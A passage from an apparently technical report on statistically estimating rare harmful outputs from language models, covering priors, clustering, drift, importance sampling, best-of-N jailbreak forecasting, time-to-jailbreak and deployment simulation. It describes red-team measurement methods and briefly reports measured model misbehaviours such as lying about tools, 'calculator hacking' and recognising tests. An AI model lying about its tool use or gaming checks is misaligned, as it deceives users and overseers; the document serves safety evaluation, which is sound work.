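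This estimate covers only reported incidents, and it rises with traffic even if the model stays the same. A developer who knows the traffic can correct for this by measuring exposure in conversations instead of months. For rare outputs, the gamma and beta updates then give nearly the same estimate.

### When the count is zero

If the developer had found no harmful conversations, the observed rate and the standard error from the textbook formula would both be zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the interval then has zero width and wrongly suggests certainty.

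The rule of three gives a better answer, a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* when *n* conversations contain no harmful output. If the chance of a harmful output in each conversation is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exact upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 100,000 conversations with no harmful output, the limit is about 3 per 100,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

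Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic in reverse. They note that with 100,000 samples, a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. Neither calculation gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that would require a prior.

A common default is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which has the weight of one observation. After *k* harmful outputs in *n* conversations, the posterior mean is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of the chance as equally probable and has the weight of two observations. The table shows what each method gives after no harmful outputs in 100,000 conversations.

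| Method | Estimate, per 100,000 | 95% upper limit, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count with the rule of three | 0 | 3.0 |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Expert's prior, Beta(2, 19,998) | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The choice of default prior matters most when no harmful conversations have been observed. The Jeffreys and uniform priors both aim to add as little information as possible, but in this case the uniform prior's estimate is twice the Jeffreys prior's. With 3 harmful conversations, the Jeffreys prior would give 3.5 and the uniform prior 4.0, a much smaller relative difference.

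Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys formula to score forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT because their score takes the logarithm of the predicted rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. They preferred Jeffreys to the uniform prior because it adds half as many imaginary observations. But smoothing a zero adds no information about the true rate. For extremist content, three earlier models had no failures on a set of difficult prompts, so their smoothed rates could differ only because the tests had different sizes. A line fitted through those rates predicted 0.1 extremist outputs per 100,000 turns for the next model, GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 4.6.

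*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put what they know into the prior, since default priors can give conflicting results. It also warns that using an upper limit as the estimate, as a precaution, can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose a harmful reply reaches a user only if the model complies and a filter then misses it, and each has passed 1,000 independent tests without failing. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 9 in a million, while multiplying the two Jeffreys means gives 0.25 in a million. The first figure is 36 times the second, even if the model and the filter fail independently.

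Bowyer and colleagues are more wary of informative priors. They accept that such a prior can narrow an interval, but say the information needed to choose one well is often unavailable or unreliable, and a badly chosen prior introduces bias. They use uniform priors throughout. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as intended, even with very few questions.

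Those simulations mostly concerned benchmark accuracy, where any value from 0 to 100% may be realistic. For rare harmful outputs, a uniform prior is a strong and implausible assumption, because it gives a 99.99% probability that the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. After 100 harmless test conversations, the uniform prior gives an estimate of about 1 in 100, while the estimate from the expert's Beta(2, 19,998) prior stays at almost exactly 1 in 10,000. With so little data, the prior determines the estimate, so a careful analyst would show both.

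### How little a clean result may prove

A zero count can also leave the analyst almost where they started. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with only two possible values for the chance, a higher one and one half as large. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher value by

[(1 − *p*_high)/(1 − *p*_low)]^*n*.

If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 harmless responses multiply the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of the higher rate at about 43%. In this second case, a single harmful response among the 520 would have multiplied the odds by 1.54, making the result more informative than one with no harmful responses.

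Kaur calculates that shifting the odds tenfold takes about 460 tests with no harmful outputs when the higher value is 1 in 100, and about 46,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm.

### Harmful outputs that come in clusters

These calculations treat each conversation as a separate piece of evidence about the chance. If one user finds a jailbreak and repeats it in ten conversations, the sample contains ten harmful outputs but closer to one discovery. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to safety tests, is the design effect:

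design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the average number of sampled cases in a cluster, such as one user's conversations or all uses of one attack. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if cases in the same cluster are no more alike than cases in different clusters, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If, for example, clusters contain 41 conversations with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5. The developer's 100,000 conversations then carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones, and the 3 harmful ones count as 0.6. Starting from Beta(2, 19,998), the posterior mean becomes 2.6/40,000, or 6.5 per 100,000 instead of 4.2. The 95% interval widens to about 1.1 to 16 per 100,000, so the expert's original figure is plausible again. With no harmful conversations, the upper limit from the rule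 of three would rise from 3 to about 15 per 100,000.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also create clusters. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, in which the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. If all five responses to each prompt had agreed, the design effect would have been 5, and the 1,640 responses would have given only as much information as 328 independent ones. They did not always agree, since for one flagged prompt the model went wrong in only about half of its responses. Anthropic did not report how many individual responses were harmful, so we can estimate the rate per prompt (0.33 to 3.09%) but not the rate per response.

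Kaur treats the effective sample size as a rough approximation and prefers to model the clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues do this by giving each cluster its own chance, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall chance. A parameter *d* controls how close the clusters' chances are to the overall chance, and the correlation within a cluster is 1/(*d* + 1). In their simulations, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size they tried. With small samples, intervals from clustered standard errors, the standard frequentist correction, contained it less often than intended.

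An analyst can't learn much about the correlation from three harmful conversations, whichever statistical model they use, so they have to take its value from earlier data or from judgement. The developer can check whether the three conversations came from one user or several. Sampling one conversation per user would remove one source of clustering, but the estimate would then give every user equal weight, however much they used the AI model.

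### Rates that drift

Updating also goes wrong if the chance changes while the analyst is adding up counts. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for several versions of ChatGPT. In the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one version than between that version and the next, but the largest shifts tended to come with new versions. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during deployment, so the researchers couldn't separate changes in users from changes in the product.

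Suppose the developer in the invented example continues to sample 100,000 conversations a week and finds 3, 4, 3, 14 and 12 harmful ones. An analyst who assumes a constant chance would get a posterior mean of 7.3 per 100,000 after five weeks, with a 95% interval of 5.2 to 9.8. The additional data has made the analyst more confident in the estimate, but the interval excludes both the average for the first three weeks (3.3) and the average for the last two (13).

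The posterior can provide a warning before this happens. After three weeks, it gave a probability of about 1 in 2,000 of finding 14 or more harmful conversations in the fourth week. A count that improbable should prompt someone to read the conversations, which may reveal a new jailbreak, a fault in the grader or one persistent user. Each calls for a different correction.

One remedy is to discount old data. Before adding each week's counts, the analyst multiplies *a* and *b* by a factor below 1, which leaves the mean unchanged but reduces its weight. With a factor of one half and 100,000 new conversations a week, the total weight settles near 200,000. The estimate then tracks gradual drift well but is less precise when the rate is stable. The analyst can choose the factor that would have best predicted the counts in earlier weeks.

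Another remedy is a change point, a date after which the chance takes a new value. If the developer installed a safeguard on a known day, that day is an obvious candidate. Otherwise, the analyst can compare possible dates. With the Beta(2, 19,998) prior for each period, the five counts are about 460 times as probable if the chance changed after week three as if it stayed constant. If the analyst had initially given a 50% probability to a single change and considered all four possible dates equally likely, the probability of a change would now be about 99%.

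| Treatment of the five weeks | Estimate for the current chance, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One constant chance | 7.3 |
| Old counts lose half their weight each week | 10.5 |
| New chance from week four | 12.7 |

The analyst's assumption about change therefore matters more here than the expert's original prior. An expert who revises the figure directly must also decide whether the last two weeks reflect a lasting change.

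### New versions and shared information

When a developer replaces a model, the old counts describe a different system. Discarding them wastes evidence, but treating them as counts from the new model can be much worse. For hateful content, Williams and colleagues measured 11.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1 and 17.8 for GPT-5.2, from about 200,000 conversations each. Pooling all three gives about 22 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 26. The next version, GPT-5.4, had a rate of 39.0, well above that interval.

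A hierarchical model avoids this error by giving each version its own chance of producing a harmful output and treating those chances as draws from a common distribution. The data determine how widely the distribution spreads, so the more alike the versions' records are, the more each version's estimate relies on the others' records. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

After subtracting sampling variation, the three rates for hateful content imply a standard deviation between versions of about 13 per 100,000. A gamma distribution with that standard deviation and the same mean has a weight of only about 12,000 turns, although it is based on about 600,000. For a new version, it gives a 95% range of roughly 4 to 56 per 100,000, which includes the rate later observed for GPT-5.4.

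Such a prior also loses influence quickly once there are data from the new version. Suppose the first 10,000 graded turns had contained 4 hateful outputs, a rate of 40 per 100,000. Fully pooling the versions would leave the estimate at about 23 per 100,000, while the partially pooled prior would move it to about 30. Data from the old versions still steady the estimate but no longer outweigh data from the new one.

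An older NRC report compared four ways of estimating a beta prior from the failure records of similar components, and language-model researchers have recently taken up this approach for tests with few data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, for fitting hierarchical models to nested results, such as answers grouped by question, questions by subject area and subject areas by broader domain. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where running one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

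The later paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four statistical methods on question-answering benchmarks and on a benchmark of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates of performance. On the agent benchmark, a hierarchical model and a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results, were both used to estimate the effect of extra reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

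These tests measure ability, and models succeed and fail on them often enough for the groups to be compared. Harmful outputs may be so rare that most groups contain none, and then the estimates depend more on the assumed common distribution. Three versions are also very few for estimating a spread. The calculation for hateful content treats that spread as exact. A full hierarchical model would include the uncertainty about the spread, so it would give an even wider range for the next version.

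The model also assumes that the new version's rate of harmful outputs comes from the same distribution as the earlier versions' rates. If a developer adds web access or replaces the main filter, the earlier rates may not predict the new one well. The analyst could widen the common distribution to allow for this, but someone who understands the change would need to judge by how much.

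## Controlled tests: estimating rare harmful outputs from few samples

Before release, a developer can test the new version instead of relying on the records of earlier ones. But if the chance of a harmful output is 1 in 100,000 per query, a test with 1,000 queries has only about a 1% probability of producing one. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such small chances from small tests. Some extrapolate from the test queries that come closest to producing a harmful output, while others sample from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often.

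*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) first posed the problem for language models. Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a model output one particular token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Later researchers have applied similar ideas to full answers from much larger models.

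### Elicitation probability

A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled output is harmful. An analyst can estimate it by sending the query many times and calculating the fraction of harmful outputs. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.003.

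If each query gets one answer, the chance of a harmful output per query is the average elicitation probability across all the queries that users send. A few queries may account for most of that chance. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the rest have almost none. The chance is then about 1 in 20,000, but a test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% probability of containing none of the risky ones. Sampling more answers to the same 1,000 queries wouldn't help. The analyst has to use the riskiest queries in the test to infer how risky the worst queries in deployment will be.

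### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

Jones and colleagues start by converting the elicitation probability *p* of each test query into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22, 1 in 1,000 scores −1.93, and one half scores 0.37. The score always rises with *p*, so the ranking of the queries stays the same.

They then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100. They fit a straight line through these ten points,

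score(*n*) = *c* + *d* log *n*,

where 1 query in *n* has at least that score. To forecast the riskiest query in a larger deployment, they extend the line to the number of queries expected and convert the score back to a probability.

In an invented example, the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 for the top 1 in 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. The score therefore rises by 0.29 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

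| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 1 in 49 |

The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel type, the highest scores have a nearly straight-line relationship with log *n*. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. This is a reasonable guess, but they don't prove it, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

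### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then split them into test and deployment sets. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model.

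They compared their method, which concentrates on the ten highest test scores, with a log-normal fit, a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same with 100 test queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| The same with 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

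An error of 1.7 powers of ten means a forecast is off by a factor of about 50. The line method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method gives no uncertainty range for each forecast, so a developer couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would be badly wrong.

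The method did better at avoiding underestimates, which are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Extra test queries also improved the method much more than they improved the log-normal fit, probably because the ten highest of 1,000 scores represent the extremes better than the ten highest of 100.

A regulator may care more about the probability of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment than about its riskiest query. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast this probability for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with one answer per query. They simulated these deployments by reusing queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit. They found that a deployment could be likely to produce a harmful output even when no single query had a high elicitation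 probability.

They also ran a smaller but more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each query and looking for a key term anywhere in the answer. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 powers of ten, but elicitation probabilities were much higher in this test, which left less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

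A developer using a chance model could use a forecast of this kind as the prior. Suppose a forecast of the overall rate were as reliable as the main worst-query forecasts, with a 72% probability that the truth lies within a factor of ten. A beta prior with that spread has a first parameter of about 0.45, so it carries less weight than half an observed harmful output. If the forecast were 1 in 10,000, the prior would be equivalent to about 4,500 conversations. Such a forecast is useful mainly before release, because a large sample outweighs it. After 3 harmful conversations in a sample of 100,000, the estimate would be 3.3 per 100,000, close to the observed rate of 3.

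### Importance sampling

An analyst needs tens of thousands of answers to a single query to estimate an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The analyst samples from a different model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model gives answer *x* to the query, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From *k* answers by the altered model, the estimate is

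(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ).

The analyst weights each harmful answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the altered model. In an invented example, a query has only two possible harmful answers, and the analyst draws 500 answers from the altered model.

| Harmful answer | Probability in the tested model | Probability in the altered model | Weight, *P*/*Q* | Times drawn |
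|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 52 |
| Second | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 47 |

The estimate is (52 × 0.0008 + 47 × 0.0002)/500, or 0.000102, and the true value is 0.0001. If the analyst had drawn 500 answers from the tested model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

The method can fail badly if the two models tend to produce different harmful answers. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, which the tested model gives 9 times in 10,000 and the altered model only once in 100,000. The true elicitation probability is now 0.001. In 99.5% of samples of 500, the third answer won't appear, and the estimate will stay near 0.0001. If it appears once, its weight of 90 will raise the estimate to about 0.18. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but an analyst who runs the test once will probably get about a tenth of the true value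 and see no sign of the error.

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to the inputs instead of the outputs, drawing more of the inputs that made the target token likely. This did best of the methods they tried, but it requires finding inputs that produce the rare output. If the search fails, the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no examples. They split the model's internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined parts from different inputs as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate.

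### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities of 313 harmful requests to five open models. For each model, they made a less safe version by adjusting its internal activations so that it refused less often. They then brought this version closer to the original, for example by letting the original model take over after the first part of an answer. Making the two models more similar reduces variation in the importance weights, which makes the estimate more stable.

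With 1,000 answers per request from the less safe version, most estimates agreed with the rates in 10,000 answers from the original. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions, and the reduction in answers needed was larger when these were rarer.

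The comparison provides little evidence about the very smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues left out requests that had produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, because the plain count gave them nothing to compare with. Even a count of 10 harmful answers in 10,000 tries has a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 per 10,000. For one request to the Phi-4 model, asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method gave an elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by sampling.

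Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to get round the safeguards. For the request above, the most harmful rewrite had an estimated elicitation probability of 1.5 in 1,000, 300 million times higher than for the original wording. The estimate for the original wording may be far off, but the researchers found shifts of several powers of ten in many other requests too. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

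Using 30% of the rewrites, Angell and colleagues could predict fairly well how risky the worst query in the other 70% would be. This was an easy test. If they divided the rewrites at random, nearly every request had wordings in both groups, but real users will also make requests that no tester thought of.

An analyst can also extrapolate from the less safe version to the original. One method blends the two models' predictions for each token, starting with mostly the less safe model and gradually giving the original more weight. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the harmful-answer rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's weight increased, once the rate was below 50%. Extending the line to the original alone gives an estimate of its harmful-answer rate.

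The tests used prompts to which the original model had given no harmful answer in 100 tries. The task was to find the prompts that would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries. The blending method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and did it better than importance sampling. However, the tests measured how well the method ranks prompts, and the ranking would be just as good if every estimate were ten times too high. The saving may therefore not apply to estimating the rate itself. The straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold for other models.

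Both methods require access to the model's internal workings. A developer has that access, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually doesn't and would need the developer's help.

### Success over repeated attempts

For attackers who keep trying, the useful figure is the share of requests that would succeed at least once in *N* attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this share from fewer attempts. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that, given this chance, attempts are independent. They model the chances across requests with a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, as Bowyer and colleagues did across clusters.

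For large *N*, the share of requests that never succeed shrinks in proportion to *N*^−*a*. If a share *S*ₙ has succeeded within *n* attempts, the predicted share within *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *S*ₙ) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

For example, if 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is about 88%.

A simpler approach takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success. A request with no successes in 100 attempts is then estimated to have no chance of ever succeeding. The beta model avoids this by using the pattern of success rates across all requests to estimate how many of the requests with no observed successes have a small chance rather than none.

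Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and grader. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average and about 6 points at most, compared with an average of 12.0 points for the simpler approach. They also predicted how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to succeed. In the three cases they report, these predictions were within about 20% of the actual number.

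These are good results, but the events were not rare. Between 72% and 100% of requests eventually succeeded. In five of the 12 combinations the share was above 98%, so no prediction there could be much too high. The predictions also extrapolated only ten times beyond the data. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters apply only to the chosen requests, attack method, model and grader.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. On one model, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who compared safeguards using single attempts might therefore prefer the one that gives less protection against a persistent attacker.

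### Rates across all users

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the jailbreak rate across all users of a model. It keeps only the attack term of the earlier formula for the overall rate and treats harmful outputs in ordinary use as negligible.

To estimate small probabilities, they use subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. They score each case for how close it is to a harmful output, based on the grader model's internal activations. They find the score that only a tenth of the cases exceed, generate new cases above that score, and repeat. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. This needs roughly 100,000 cases, while plain sampling would need about 10 million to get within 10% of the true value.

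A high score doesn't always mean an output is harmful, so the researchers correct the result using labelled examples. Suppose 2 in 10,000 outputs score above the final threshold, 60% of those are harmful, and 75% of all harmful outputs score above it. The corrected estimate is 0.0002 × 0.6/0.75, or 1.6 in 10,000.

Wang and colleagues' estimates had errors 400 to 500 times smaller than those from traditional subset simulation on an image-recognition task where they could measure the true failure rate. For jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates came from a limited sample and had a margin of error of about 28%, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%.

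The rarity in this test also came from an assumption. Attacks succeeded 5 to 25% of the time, but the researchers assumed that as few as 1 user in 1,000 was an attacker. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, about 900 independent attempts are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value. An analyst could then multiply that estimate by the assumed share of attackers to get the overall rate, without any simulation. The test didn't estimate the share of attackers, which is harder to find out.

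When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% after they refitted it on new labelled examples. A developer would therefore need labelled examples of a new attack before trusting the estimate.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the final estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability, provided the estimate at each stage is not too high on average. This holds even if the analyst stops early. The guarantee doesn't rule out an underestimate, which would usually worry a regulator more.

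### When test queries differ from real ones

These estimates apply to the kinds of queries in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is close to judging them exchangeable. Their experiments met this assumption by design, because one model wrote all the queries and the researchers then split them into test and deployment sets. The experiments therefore tested whether the method works for a larger number of queries, but not for different kinds of queries.

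A small difference between test queries and real ones can matter when the rate of harmful outputs is low. Suppose the test omits a kind of query that makes up 1 in 1,000 real queries and has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100. These queries add 1 harmful output per 100,000 real queries. A developer who estimated a rate of 1 in a million from the test would then be too low by a factor of about 11, even if the estimate was exactly right for the kinds of queries tested.

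Angell and colleagues tested only single requests, on models that don't reason at length before answering. They suggest extending the method to whole conversations by simulating the user's replies, but the result would depend on how realistic those replies are. A developer can also build tests from past conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation. Such tests are closer to ordinary use, but past conversations can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

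### Time to a jailbreak

Because skilled attackers adapt, some testers report how much effort a successful attack takes instead of a success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second.

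The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no result would show no difference between these two models. The time taken to jailbreak them differs by a factor of about 40. The time also varies widely by type of harm within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on the institute's tests, said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer who published only the 5-hour figure would make the model look much safer than it is overall.

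Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough" measure. It depends on the expert's skill and on which attacks are already public, and the 10-minute result used an already known weakness. The institute also notes that its test doesn't check whether the model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

A related measure is the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost less than about $14,000.

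To turn either measure into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many people would make the effort and how often they would use the jailbreak afterwards. If an expert needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak, very few users may ever find one, but one of them could post it online for others to copy. To include this in a chance model, the analyst has to judge how probable such a discovery is and how quickly the developer would block the jailbreak. Counts from earlier jailbreaks may help in estimating the developer's speed, but the probability of discovery depends on attackers who, in Davies's experience, develop more sophisticated methods each time the defences improve.

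## Sampled user traffic: forecasts checked against deployment

Controlled tests can measure how a model responds to a query, but they don't show how often real users will send such queries. A developer whose earlier model is already in use has a record of what its users send. Williams and colleagues used records of ChatGPT traffic to forecast how often new versions would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real traffic after release. The forecasts were usually close to the observed rates, but so was the much simpler assumption that the old rates would continue.

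### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and delete everything after each one. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader labels it for each category of harmful output. The forecast is the share of replies the grader labels harmful. After release, the researchers run the same grader on a random sample of real conversations with the new model.

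Each replay produces only one new reply. The earlier replies still come from the old model, and no user responds to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier versions. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who misuse ChatGPT may be more likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the rates for all traffic could be higher than those in the sample.

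For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories. They publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts are the stronger test.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of conventional tests.

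### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

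Some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so any forecast that preserves this pattern will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous version's rates are used as the forecast.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which covers only disallowed content and uses difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%).

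Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremist-content prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold. The simulation's advantage was smaller over all 27 comparable cases, where it was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

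The researchers also looked for harmful behaviours that were not on their list. An automated audit of the GPT-5.1 simulation would have found calculator hacking before release, and the audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found nothing new. In 700,000 conversations, any new behaviour with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 would very probably have occurred at least ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch anything that frequent. The evidence for this is weak, because the only new behaviour they could test it on was calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

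### The old rate as a rival forecast

The results did not support the first registered hypothesis, which was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's measured rates would. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with GPT-5.2's rates smoothed by the Jeffreys prior.

| Harmful outputs per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
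| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was much more accurate than the old rate in the first three rows and less accurate in the last three. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as the simulation forecast and about three times as common as the old rate implied.

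To compare the methods, the researchers scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the observed count. For *k* harmful replies among *n*, the score is

−[*k* log *p* + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)]/*n*,

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66).

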